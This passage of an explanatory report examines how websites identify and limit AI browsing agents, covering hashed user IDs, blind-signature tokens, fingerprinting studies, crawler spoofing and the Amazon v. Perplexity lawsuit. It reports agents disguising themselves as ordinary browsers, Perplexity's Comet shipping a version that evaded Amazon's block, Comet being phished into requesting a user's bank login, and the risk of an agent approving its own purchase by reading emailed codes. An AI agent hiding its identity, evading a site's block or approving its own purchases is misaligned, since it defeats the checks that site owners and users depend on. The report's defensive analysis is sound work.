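Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the documentation for the feature, says that each hash is unique to a "zone", its term for a domain it manages. If Max uses the same email address everywhere, the codes might look like this (the values are invented):

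| Site | Username | Hashed User ID |
|---|---|---|
| airline.example, Monday | max@mail.example | 7c1f40... |
| airline.example, Tuesday | max@mail.example | 7c1f40... |
| hotel.example | max@mail.example | e09b26... |

The airline can connect Monday's visit to Tuesday's because the code is stable. The airline and the hotel can't find their common customers just by comparing codes. This protects Ruth from tracking, but it also lets Max do the same thing to another airline tomorrow. The operator can't look up the code, so including it in a complaint to the operator doesn't help.

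The airline can find out who Max is without reversing the hash, because it runs the accounts and can match the hash to the login. The hash mostly protects users from other people who see it, such as an outside analyst or a thief who steals the airline's security logs.

How well the identifier protects users depends on how Cloudflare computes it. The documentation mentions both hashing and encrypting, which are different operations. Anyone with the key can undo encryption. Nobody can directly undo a good hash, but an attacker can hash a list of likely usernames and look for matches. Lee mentions a leaked database of 16 billion records. With a fast hash function, one graphics card can try more than a billion guesses a second, so it could get through a list of that length in well under a minute. Mixing a secret key into the hash would prevent this, because an attacker without the key couldn't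 test guesses. Neither Lee nor the documentation mentions such a key or gives the algorithm.

Cloudflare itself could link one person's accounts across sites. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) calls the codes "edge-generated", meaning that the company makes them on its own servers between the visitor and the site, and usernames for a great many sites pass through those servers. Lee says that Cloudflare does not log or store the usernames for this service. Users have to trust the company on this, because the mathematics does not prevent it from linking their accounts.

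Max could get around the block by reserving seats as a guest, if the airline allows it, because there would be no login to hash. Max could also open a new account. Lee responds that creating one believable account after another is much harder than changing IP addresses, and Cloudflare also flags throwaway email addresses at sign-up.

Accounts can also be stolen. Lee reports that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network use leaked credentials. If a thief's agent gets into Ruth's account, a rule blocking her hash will stop the thief, but it will also lock Ruth out unless it applies only to requests from agents. According to AiSeek, the airline can now see which agents have acted for an account before, so one that Ruth has never used would stand out.

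In mid-2026, Hashed User IDs were also available only as an early-access feature for large customers of Cloudflare's bot-management service, who had to switch it on. A small hotel that can't get the feature still has to choose between blocking the agent for all its users and putting up with the abuse.

### Privacy Pass and blind signatures

Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, works without an account. It lets a visitor show a website that the visitor has passed some check, without letting the website recognise the visitor next time. Cloudflare has accepted Privacy Pass tokens since 2019 and now handles billions of them a day, mostly for privacy relays, which hide people's IP addresses.

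The standard has four roles. The client, in this case Ruth's agent, holds the tokens. An attester checks something about the client, such as whether it has solved a puzzle or belongs to a paying customer. An issuer that trusts the attester signs the tokens. The origin, here the airline, decides which issuers to trust and what to do with a valid token. One company can fill several of these roles.

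With an ordinary signature, the issuer would see each token it signed. If the issuer and the airline later compared records, they could tell that a token spent on a flight to Boston was the one issued to Ruth. A blind signature prevents this by letting the issuer sign a token without seeing it.

One kind of blind signature uses RSA, which can be demonstrated with tiny numbers. Suppose the issuer's public key consists of N = 33 and e = 3, and its private key is d = 7. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder (written "mod 33"). To check a signature, anyone can cube it, divide by 33 and see whether the remainder is the original number. Ruth's agent gets and spends a token as follows:

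1. The agent picks a random number for the token, 4, and a secret blinding factor, 2.
2. It hides the 4 by computing 4 × 2³ = 32, and sends 32 to the issuer.
3. The attester confirms that the agent has passed the check. The issuer signs the 32 by computing 32⁷ mod 33, which happens to be 32 again, and sends back the result.
4. The agent removes the blinding factor. Dividing by 2 in this arithmetic means multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34, which leaves a remainder of 1. The agent computes 32 × 17 = 544, which leaves a remainder of 16. This is the final signature.
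5. The agent gives the airline the number 4 and the signature 16.
6. The airline computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the signature is valid. It records the 4 so that nobody can spend the token again.

Signing the 4 openly would have given the same 16, since 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The blinding works because the issuer's private key undoes the cubing. Raising 2³ to the 7th power mod 33 gives 2, so the agent receives the signature it wants multiplied by 2.

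The issuer saw only the number 32, which could also have hidden other tokens. For example, the number 5 with a blinding factor of 7 also gives 32, since 5 × 7³ = 1,715, which leaves a remainder of 32. Even if the issuer and the airline pool their records, they can't tell from the arithmetic which token went to Ruth.

These numbers are far too small to be secure, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real keys use an N of more than 600 digits, and real tokens replace the 4 with a hash of random data and details such as the token's issuer.

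The airline could limit Max to five seat reservations a day by requiring one such token for each reservation and accepting only tokens from an issuer that gives each user five a day. The issuer would know that Max had collected five tokens but not where Max used them, and the airline would not know that they all came from the same user.

The tokens give users only limited privacy. Cloudflare warns that sites may still link visits through IP addresses, cookies, logins or timing. If Ruth logs in to buy her ticket, the airline knows who she is, with or without a token. If her agent signs its requests, the airline knows that she is one of the operator's 10,000 users. That is a reasonably large group, but someone who signs from a personal domain is the only person in theirs. The tokens also give users of a hosted agent no privacy from its operator.

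### Credentials with limits and balances

Suppose the issuer instead gives each agent 100 tokens in the morning, and the airline notices what Max is doing after the second token. Nobody can cancel the other 98, because nobody can tell which tokens are Max's.

The airline also has no standard way to report that abusive visitors keep using a particular issuer's tokens. According to Cloudflare, this makes it hard for new issuers to establish themselves, since sites can't easily learn whose tokens to trust. Each token also works only once, so a busy agent has to keep going back to the issuer for more.

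Cloudflare is helping to develop two newer designs. With Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials (ARC), the agent can use one credential a fixed number of times, say five per site per day. Each time, it computes a tag from a secret in the credential, the site and date, and a counter, and proves that the counter is within the limit. The five tags look unrelated to one another. A sixth use would have to repeat a counter value, producing a tag the airline had already seen. ARC saves the agent repeated trips to the issuer, but it doesn't let the airline cut Max off after the second reservation.

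Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) let a site hold one user to account without naming them by giving each credential a balance. Suppose Max's agent has 100 credits and the airline requires ten to reserve a seat. The agent spends ten and proves that its hidden balance is large enough. The airline then issues a new credential for the remaining 90 without learning that number. If the airline sees abuse, it can withhold the new credential. Max then loses the 90 credits, though the airline doesn't learn whose they were. Cloudflare says this lets a client prove something like "I have a good history with this service" without revealing who it is.

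But the airline has to notice the abuse in time. If it discovers on Thursday that a reservation made on Tuesday was fraudulent, Max already has a new credential that the airline can't connect to the old one. The airline might also suspect Ruth's agent by mistake and withhold her credits. To appeal, she would have to give up some of her anonymity by showing that the lost credential was hers.

| | Hashed User ID | Privacy Pass token | ARC | ACT |
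|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for visitors who aren't logged in | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The site can recognise a returning user | Yes | No | No | No |
| The site can cut a user off before the limit | Yes | No | No | Yes, at the next payment |
| The site can act on abuse it discovers days later | Yes | No | No | No |

Based on the table, it seems best to use both approaches. Anonymous credentials suit searches and other requests that take little computing to serve, where the main danger is volume. A purchase usually involves an account anyway, and the airline often learns of problems weeks later, so it needs something like a Hashed User ID.

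*Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Cloudflare and the browser makers Google, Microsoft and Mozilla were also developing anonymous tokens, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Cloudflare, quoted by Search Engine Journal, says that sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" would issue the tokens, which browsers could then show to other sites to prove "that a human is in the loop". PACT was not yet live at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026).

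*Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, is more critical. It points out that authorised bots could also present the tokens, and that it is unclear what strong knowledge of personhood means when software can qualify. This is a serious gap for agents, because a token might show that Ruth has an established account somewhere, but not that she is watching what her agent does.

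### Decentralized, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare argues that any system for controlling access on the internet can have only two of three properties: decentralized, anonymous and accountable. It describes each pair:

| Pair | What Cloudflare says about it |
|---|---|
| Decentralized and anonymous | The web's default. A blocked visitor can come back under a new account with a clean reputation. |
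| Decentralized and accountable | Systems such as "Log in with" buttons. Users must register, and a third party learns what they do. |
| Anonymous and accountable | Probably needs governance, rules and enforcement. No widely used system offers both to the same party. |

For the last pair, Cloudflare finds its closest precedent in the certificate system for websites. Certificate authorities follow published rules, public logs record the certificates they issue, and failures of this governance have consequences. Nothing similar exists for the visitors' side of the connection.

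Taking away a credential holds an anonymous user to account only if the user can't easily get another. Somebody therefore has to ration credentials, which gets harder as the number of independent issuers grows. Suppose 20 issuers each give every user five tokens a day. If the airline accepts tokens from all 20, Max can reserve 100 seats a day. Accepting only one issuer limits Max to five, but that issuer then decides who can use the site anonymously.

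The choice is a matter of degree. An airline that accepts three issuers limits Max to 15 seats and still lets Ruth choose among them. A deposit could also partly provide all three properties. Each site could sell anonymous credits to anyone for $5 and keep the money of users who misbehave. No central body would have to approve anyone, and no site would need a user's name, as long as the payment was anonymous too. But Max would never have more than $5 at stake, which is little protection against a fraudulent $640 ticket, and poorer users would find the deposit harder to pay.

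The strength of the conflict also depends on what "accountable" means. Limiting how much a user does doesn't require knowing who they are. Banning an offender permanently requires a way to recognise them when they return. Making someone pay for damage requires a person or company that a court can reach. An anonymous credential can't provide this last kind of accountability unless someone, such as the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues proposed, holds the user's identity and can disclose it.

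Hosted agents already have such an intermediary: the operator, which usually knows its customers. Ruth can therefore be anonymous to the airline while the operator remains answerable for her agent. But no general rules require operators to answer complaints or protect their users' names, so Cloudflare seems right that this pair needs governance.

The three-way choice is best read as a description of existing systems, not a law that also binds future ones. Such a law would defeat Cloudflare's own project. The company calls decentralization mandatory on the open web and says it wants a web that is private, open and accountable, though it concedes that it doesn't yet fully know how to build one.

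### What an agent reveals about its user

Websites can already learn a lot from what people click on, but Flanagan objects that even in a well-designed system, an agent's requests may also show what a person was trying to achieve, under which constraints, and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Flanagan's examples include people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or who want to find affordable housing or work out whether they can afford to retire. A signed mandate or a recorded instruction can state such things explicitly, whereas a website could only infer them from an ordinary visit.

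Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities. In principle, a website can identify the software without identifying its user, but the information that parties exchange to establish trust in an agent may reveal who the user is. Using a different code for each site reduces this risk, and unlinkable tokens reduce it further. The Trusted Agent Delegation coalition could increase the risk if operators send every site the same details about a user. It could avoid this by having operators use a different pseudonym for each site and send only what the task requires.

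Cloudflare itself also warns that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". A token that now shows only that someone has solved a puzzle could later show that they have an approved device or a Google account. Sites might then require such proof, which would shut out people with old devices or unusual software. CBINEWS likewise fears that, under PACT, people could have to negotiate with publishers before their software qualifies for a token.

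Cloudflare replies that such gates already exist. Sites block shared proxies, demand logins and collect fingerprints, and data gathered to stop abuse can also be used to track people for advertising. Cloudflare expects more sites to require an account before showing any content if nothing better comes along. According to CBINEWS, Mozilla's Bobby Holley makes a similar case for PACT, arguing that automated traffic is driving sites to use paywalls, logins, CAPTCHAs and invasive tracking to find out whether a visitor is a person. CBINEWS responds that PACT would not block the other ways of fingerprinting visitors, so a site could ask for a token and still collect fingerprints.

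Cloudflare also argues that a request for proof is visible, unlike fingerprinting, so users can see what a site is asking for and their browser or assistant can help them refuse. This argument is good for people who browse the web themselves but weaker for agents. Ruth isn't watching when her agent answers such a request, and an agent trying to book a flight has a reason to hand over whatever the site requests. She would need to set rules in advance about what her agent may prove, and the operator would have to enforce them.

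As a safeguard, Cloudflare proposes a test: anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device or browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. If approval from particular device makers becomes the only workable proof, it says, "we should stop". CBINEWS reports that in earlier technical discussions, developers at Google and Mozilla also did not aim to exclude particular hardware, platforms or browsers. The test is clear enough for outsiders to apply, but Cloudflare doesn't say who would enforce it. Once most sites required such a proof, stopping would mean persuading each of them to give up a filter it depended on.

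## Agents that do not sign, and software that imitates them

Signatures, tokens and anonymous credentials work only if the agent or its operator cooperates, and many don't. Wang and colleagues list four of the seven agents they tested (Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern) as not taking part in Web Bot Auth. An unsigned request to the airline could come from Ruth, from her agent or from a program hunting for passwords. The airline can look for clues in the visitor's behaviour and connection, or limit the damage any visitor could do.

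### Recognising an agent by its habits

People move the mouse in curves, type unevenly and make mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agents' pointers jumped straight to each button. ChatGPT agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V even when its browser was identified as running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, normally filled in a field without pressing any keys.

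To test whether such habits could identify agents, Wang and colleagues ran each agent 1,000 times, divided among flight-booking, shopping and forum tasks, and had 56 students do the same tasks. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses members of a group or puts outsiders in it.

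Two other studies added network clues, such as the visitor's IP address and the way its software opens an encrypted connection. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents and several older kinds of bot on websites with various defences. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) observed six agents, 30 people and three ordinary crawlers on pages with features such as hidden buttons and delayed pop-ups.

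| Study | Sample | Score from one kind of clue | Score from all clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 1,000 runs each; 56 students | Browser 0.82, behaviour 0.999 (F1) | 1.00 (F1) |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 1,383 visits by 6 agents, older bots and the researchers | Network address 60%, encrypted connection 45%, browser 93% (accuracy) | 99.3% (accuracy) |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 30 runs each; 30 people; 3 crawlers | Encrypted connection 77%, request headers 82%, timing 86%, behaviour 100% (accuracy) | 100% (accuracy) |

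Network clues work best on hosted agents. An agent running on Ruth's laptop uses her IP address, and Fayolle and colleagues found that such agents often open encrypted connections just as the user's own browser does. Network clues also failed to distinguish some companies' agents from one another. The connections and headers of the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents looked so alike that Kang and colleagues' classifier never recognised Gemini from them.

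### When the agent or the task changes

These scores are for agents that were in the classifiers' training data. Wang and colleagues' classifier labels every visitor as one of seven agents or as human, so it would mislabel an eighth agent. It might still distinguish that agent from a human, but they did not test this.

When the classifier was trained on two of the three tasks and tested on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone dropped from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. With browser traits added, the score was between 0.93 and 0.97. An airline would therefore need training data from pages like its own.

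Kang and colleagues' perfect score may also be partly due to their test pages. Four of the six agents skipped the last task in every run, and the classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened, information that would not help identify those agents on another site. The researchers did not test new versions or configurations of the agents, and they expect accuracy to fall as agents change.

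Fayolle and colleagues examined one kind of changed setting, the "stealth" modes that some tools offer, and found that these often made the tools easier to recognise. The stealth mode of Crawl4AI, an open-source crawler, reported the state of a browser permission as "default", which is not a standard value. Browser Use's stealth mode connected mostly from IP addresses with a record of abuse, which its ordinary cloud service rarely did. But the classifier was also trained on these modes, so its 99.3% score doesn't show how well it would recognise a tool disguised in a new way.

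None of the studies tested an agent built to imitate human movement. Kang and colleagues expect convincing imitation to be expensive but leave testing this to future work. Most current agents have had little need to imitate people. Of the seven agents in Wang and colleagues' study, Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. In Fayolle and colleagues' study, two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence, including a CAPTCHA that stopped most of the others, with one of the AI models tested.

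The human samples are too small to show how often a site would mistake a person for an agent. If the true rate were one in ten, a test on 30 people would still show no mistakes about 4% of the time. Even much lower error rates matter on a busy site. Suppose 2,000 of the airline's 100,000 daily visitors are agents, and a classifier catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of people. It would flag 1,980 agents and 980 people, so about a third of the visitors it flagged would be human.

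### The cost to human visitors

To find the agents, the site has to record how every visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse, and these records can also identify people. A study of 150,000 users over two years by Crichton and others, cited by Kang and colleagues, found that a person's browsing behaviour removes 78–85% of their anonymity in the first minute of a session. Wang and colleagues' classifier needs about a minute of behaviour, together with browser traits, to be most accurate. The two studies measured different behaviour, but a site that records enough to recognise an agent may well collect enough to recognise a returning customer.

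The researchers took privacy precautions that a shop has little reason to copy. Wang and colleagues hashed the students' IP addresses, and Kang and colleagues had participants use a researcher's laptop so that their own addresses would not reach the server. Using the laptop weakened the experiment, because all the human network traces came from one machine. A site could at least keep the classifier's result and delete the recordings.

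Some people would also be more likely than others to be falsely accused, because their browsing resembles the agents' habits. Someone who can't use a mouse may navigate entirely by keyboard, and a password manager fills in fields without typing.

### Tracing a chatbot by what it repeats

A site can sometimes use a chatbot's later answers to work out who visited it. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each visiting program received its own version of the details, called canary tokens. One might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said that Alice came from Los Angeles, its information had probably come through the second visitor.

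The researchers treated two visits as coming from the same program if the User-Agent and the network matched. After two months they questioned 22 chatbots, 18 of which repeated enough tokens to be useful. A single token could match by chance, with a probability of at most about one in 1,000, so they ignored any visitor linked to a chatbot by only one token.

Six of the 18 chatbots (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) repeated text that the sites had given to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers. The text Kimi repeated had gone to visitors using a long list of names, including those of several Chinese browsers. A site that blocked only declared AI crawlers would have let these visitors in. The repeated text doesn't show who ran the visiting software, since a chatbot's developer might buy text from a supplier.

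The researchers counted ten chatbots that repeated text served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. The crawlers' network addresses matched those search engines, so the crawlers were probably genuine and the chatbots were using search results. Blocking a chatbot's own crawler would not stop the chatbot from getting content this way. Twelve chatbots kept repeating the sites' content after the researchers took some sites offline and told all bots to stay away from the others, though copies already existed by then.

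The method finds connections that neither signatures nor fingerprints would reveal, but only when the information reappears where someone can see it. An agent that books a seat and tells only its user leaves nothing to match. The experiment was also small, with questions sent from a single campus.

### How often software borrows a name

Most figures on the spoofing of AI crawlers and agents come from companies that sell protection against it. An exception is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), in which Kim, Bock and colleagues examined traffic to their own institution's websites. They reasoned that a company usually runs its bot from one network, so when at least 90% of the requests under a bot's name came from one network, they flagged the rest as probable fakes.

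They found possible spoofing of 18 well-known bots, at low rates. For example, 99.76% of the requests labelled as OpenAI's GPTBot came from a Microsoft network, so at most 0.24% were suspect. They suggest that the institution's filters may already have removed many impostors. The method also misses impostors who rent servers from Microsoft, which anyone can do.

Security vendors report higher rates. HUMAN Security found that 5.7% of requests with an AI crawler's name did not come from the right network. DataDome's *AI traffic report* gives PerplexityBot the highest rate, at nearly 2.4%. The two vendors' figures can't both describe the web as a whole, because DataDome's highest rate is lower than HUMAN Security's average. They probably reflect different customers and periods. DataDome also counted 7.9 million fake requests in the name of ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses when it fetches pages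 for a person.

*Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* (2026), from a third vendor, GreyNoise, describes a campaign in which scanners at 824 addresses used six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The scanners copied the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot exactly. They were looking for files that contain passwords and access keys, which no genuine crawler has reason to request. One of the forged names was "Google-Extended", which site owners write in robots.txt but no Google crawler sends, so all 263,849 sessions that used it were fake.

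GreyNoise checked the 824 addresses against the companies' published lists, and none matched. A site that made the same check would have caught all of these scanners without needing signatures, but many sites don't check. According to PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026), DataDome visited 698,214 websites under a fake AI assistant's name, and 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged it.

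All these figures cover only software that falsely identifies itself as a known bot. They leave out agents that pass for a person using Chrome. Amazon accuses Perplexity's agent of doing this in a lawsuit.

### Which tricks a signature stops

Signatures would defeat the fake ClaudeBot if Anthropic signed all of ClaudeBot's requests and sites refused unsigned requests in its name. The scanners could still copy the name but could not produce the signature. Signatures have an advantage over address lists when an operator's addresses change often or when other customers of the same cloud company share them. Several other tricks would still work:

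| Trick | Why the signature check doesn't stop it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses an ordinary browser name and doesn't sign | The site has no reason to expect a signature | Fingerprinting, or limits on what any visitor can do |
| A thief signs with a stolen key | The signature is valid until sites drop the key | Short-lived copies of the key directory |
| A hostile user gives orders to an honest operator's agent | The operator really did send the request | Reports to the operator, or a code for each user |
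| A scammer signs from a lookalike domain | The signature is valid for the scammer's own domain | Lists of known domains, and care in compiling them |

A scammer can also imitate operator.example by registering operator-travel.example and publishing a key there. Software that compares the whole address with a list won't confuse the two. But an employee who sees the name in a log may think it belongs to the same company and add it to the list, and the software will then let the scammer in every time. Phishing sites exploit the same mistake when they present a valid certificate for a misleading domain.

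### Testing whether a language model is taking part

A signature made with an agent's genuine key doesn't prove that an agent sent the request, because any program that can reach the key can sign with it, even a simple script that repeats one request thousands of times. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) compare this to a bot using a person's account with that person's password.

A site that welcomes agents may want to tell them apart from scripts, which can flood it with junk using almost no computing power. An agent needs more because it has to read a page and decide what to do. CAPTCHAs protect sites by requiring some human attention. Xu and Li want a similar test that language models pass and simple programs fail. Passing it would show that a model's output played a part in the interaction, but not which model or whose.

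Their test works as follows:

1. The site picks a story template from a private collection and fills it with random names and numbers.
2. It computes the answer to a question directly from those facts.
3. It sends the visitor the story, typically about 800 words long, and the question.
4. The visitor has to work out the answer from the text, and the site compares the two answers.

In an invented example, a story gives the prices of several guesthouses, corrects one near the end, and asks which is cheapest for two nights. A model would have to account for the correction, which a script that looks for numbers near the word "price" would probably miss.

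Xu and Li gave 100 such questions to each of eight language models and two scripts. The models answered 96.5% correctly overall, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. One script, which looked for matching keywords, got 21%, and the other got 4%. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, and their median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The site took about a third of a millisecond to create a question and check the answer.

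A 21% success rate is a problem if visitors can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, a script with five attempts would pass at least once about 69% of the time (1 − 0.79⁵). If the site required three correct answers in a row, the script would pass less than 1% of the time, but a model that gets 96.5% right would pass 90% of the time, and the weakest model in the test only 61%. The two scripts were general-purpose. A script written by someone who had collected many of the questions and worked out the templates would probably do better, so Xu and Li recommend replacing the templates regularly.

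They also tried to recognise agents without asking questions. They recorded 720 visits to a mock shop: 72 by twelve people, 432 by scripted bots and 216 by agents. They trained four classifiers on two shopping tasks and tested them on a third, using different people for the test. Average accuracy was 95.8%, and every mistake confused a bot with an agent. All the bot and agent software in the test had also appeared in the training data.

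Passing the test does not show good intentions, since a scammer's agent can read a story as well as Ruth's can. A script can also use a model to pass the test and then make the submissions itself. If one pass allows 1,000 submissions, the test adds an average of fewer than two tokens per submission. More frequent tests would raise that number, but they would raise it for Ruth's agent as well.

Xu and Li's scoring rule also undercuts their argument. It gives the full 100 points to a visitor that either passes the test or presents a verified declaration that it is an agent, such as a Web Bot Auth signature. A script with a valid key would therefore get all 100 points without taking the test, even though the test is needed because scripts can have valid identities. A site that adopted the idea would need to score the two kinds of evidence separately.

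### Limiting the action instead of the actor

To guard against fake crawlers, GreyNoise recommends, among other steps, keeping password files out of the folders a web server can send. This protects the files even when the site fails to recognise a fake crawler. Sites, banks and users can apply the same idea to purchases, with spending caps, fresh confirmation and a way to undo them.

A spending cap works if someone other than the agent enforces it. Suppose Ruth's bank gives her a card number that can't be charged more than $400. The bank will decline a $640 charge for a plane ticket whether the agent made a mistake, a web page hijacked it or a thief stole the operator's key. The airline doesn't need to know an agent is involved.

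Fresh confirmation means asking Ruth again just before a risky step, such as an expensive purchase or a change to the email address on her account. The agent must not be able to answer the request for her. If the airline emails her a code and the agent can read her email, the agent can approve its own purchase. A prompt on her phone that shows the price and needs her fingerprint is safer, but if she got too many prompts, she would learn to approve them without reading.

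Being able to undo an action helps when the other two have failed. If the airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours, Ruth can cancel the wrong ticket without proving who chose it. Some actions cannot be undone, such as an agent sending personal details to a stranger. Delaying those actions would give Ruth time to object.

These controls apply to everyone, so people who never use an agent also face the extra prompts and delays. Many of the controls are also limits that have to be counted per card, per account or per some other unit. A bank can easily set a limit on Ruth's card because it knows which card she is using. If the airline allows three unpaid reservations per account, Max, the user who reserved seats without paying, can open more accounts. A limit of ten per flight doesn't require the airline to identify anyone, but Max can take all ten and leave none for Ruth. Free cancellation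 would give Max another way to tie up seats.

The airline could reduce the harm by releasing unpaid seats after ten minutes, but Max's agent could reserve them again. Limits on actions are therefore most useful against mistakes and hijacked agents, which can only do damage through one person's card or account. They are less useful against someone who repeats a small, permitted action from many accounts, because the site then has to work out which accounts the same person controls.

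## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a user's agent must identify itself

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the main court test so far of agents that pass for ordinary browsers. Perplexity makes Comet, the browser that bought the Travel Weekly reporter's ticket. Amazon wants to recognise these agents so that it can set conditions for them or block them. Perplexity argues that people may shop with whatever software they like.

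### What Comet did and what Amazon demanded

*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from EFF, Mozilla and three other organisations, explains how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon. Its optional agent, the Assistant, analyses the page on the screen. When necessary, the Assistant sends the user's instructions and some information about the page to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model chooses the next step. The user's password stays on their computer, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

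In a letter to Perplexity on October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer complained that an earlier Perplexity feature had bought goods for customers through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). According to the letter, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop. In August 2025, the letter says, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store identified as Chrome and asked Perplexity to identify it correctly. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block.

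Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify the agent, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in the store. The last demand goes well beyond identification, because Amazon could decide to admit no agents.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon's complaint called Comet's visits a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). Perplexity called the legal threat "a bully tactic", according to Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025), and accused Amazon of caring more about ads and upselling than about customers.

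### The rulings

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled for Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). She barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept using Facebook members' accounts, with their permission, after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused her order before it took effect on March 17.

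On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the Supreme Court has read "access" as entering a system or part of one. The judges reasoned that the Assistant is a tool and not a person, so the user enters Amazon's computers with its help. Perplexity receives screenshots and returns instructions, which does not by itself count as entering them. The California claim failed for the same reason.

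According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals. Bristows' *Agentic AI* notes that the judges called Amazon's argument about security risks "weak" because the company had offered little evidence.

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and they confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. The reasoning also may not protect hosted agents. When Ruth's hosted agent books a flight, the operator's servers contact the airline, so a court could decide that the operator, rather than Ruth, is accessing the site.

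At the June hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that Perplexity must be doing the accessing because the shopping stops if Perplexity loses its connection to the user's computer. Eric Rescorla, one of the engineers who objected to the Web Bot Auth drafts, replies in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer. The agent would then work without the connection, and Amazon would probably object just as much. Rescorla also points out that a browser's maker could send the browser commands the user never asked for. The route traffic takes therefore doesn't reliably show who is in control, although the ruling relies heavily on it.

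On September 10, the appeals court denied Amazon's request for reconsideration, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something "its own servers contradicted". New evidence about how Comet works could matter, because the appeals judges limited their ruling to the record before them. The amended complaint is the latest reported step. No injunction currently keeps Comet out of Amazon, and no final judgment has been reported.

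Amazon had meanwhile started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Constantin reports that Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the Amazon store from Muse.

### The case for a duty to identify

Amazon's argument has four steps:

1. When an agent is hijacked or buys the wrong thing, the shop bears part of the cost in fraud, returns and lost trust.
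2. The shop can manage that risk only if it knows when an agent is acting.
3. The owner of a shop may set conditions for using it, and customers have agreed to Amazon's.
4. An agent must therefore say what it is, and stay out if the shop doesn't want it.

The risk in the first step is real. Kaba cites a security test in which Comet followed a phishing email to a malicious site and asked the user for their bank login. Rescorla responds that ordinary browsers also have flaws that let attackers take control, and that attackers have easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers. That comparison may not hold for long. As Rescorla acknowledges, a serious browser flaw is too valuable to use for stealing an iPad, whereas hiding text on a web page could be easy enough to be worth doing for petty theft.

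The second step is too strong, since a shop can cap spending or ask for fresh confirmation without knowing whether a visitor is an agent. Knowing would, however, let it skip the extra prompts for human customers.

The first three steps don't fully support the last. Knowing about an agent helps the shop manage risk but doesn't give it a reason to refuse every agent. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which respect a restaurant's choice not to take part. But a delivery app is a separate business that places orders for many people, while Comet works inside one customer's account. Amazon's motives are also mixed. It sells advertising on its pages and has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. In its original complaint, it objected that Comet deprives customers of the "individualized shopping experience" it has built, though customers who use Comet have presumably chosen to give up some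 of that.

### The case against it

The opposing argument, which combines points from Perplexity, EFF and Rescorla, runs as follows:

1. A customer may use Amazon and may choose the software to do it with.
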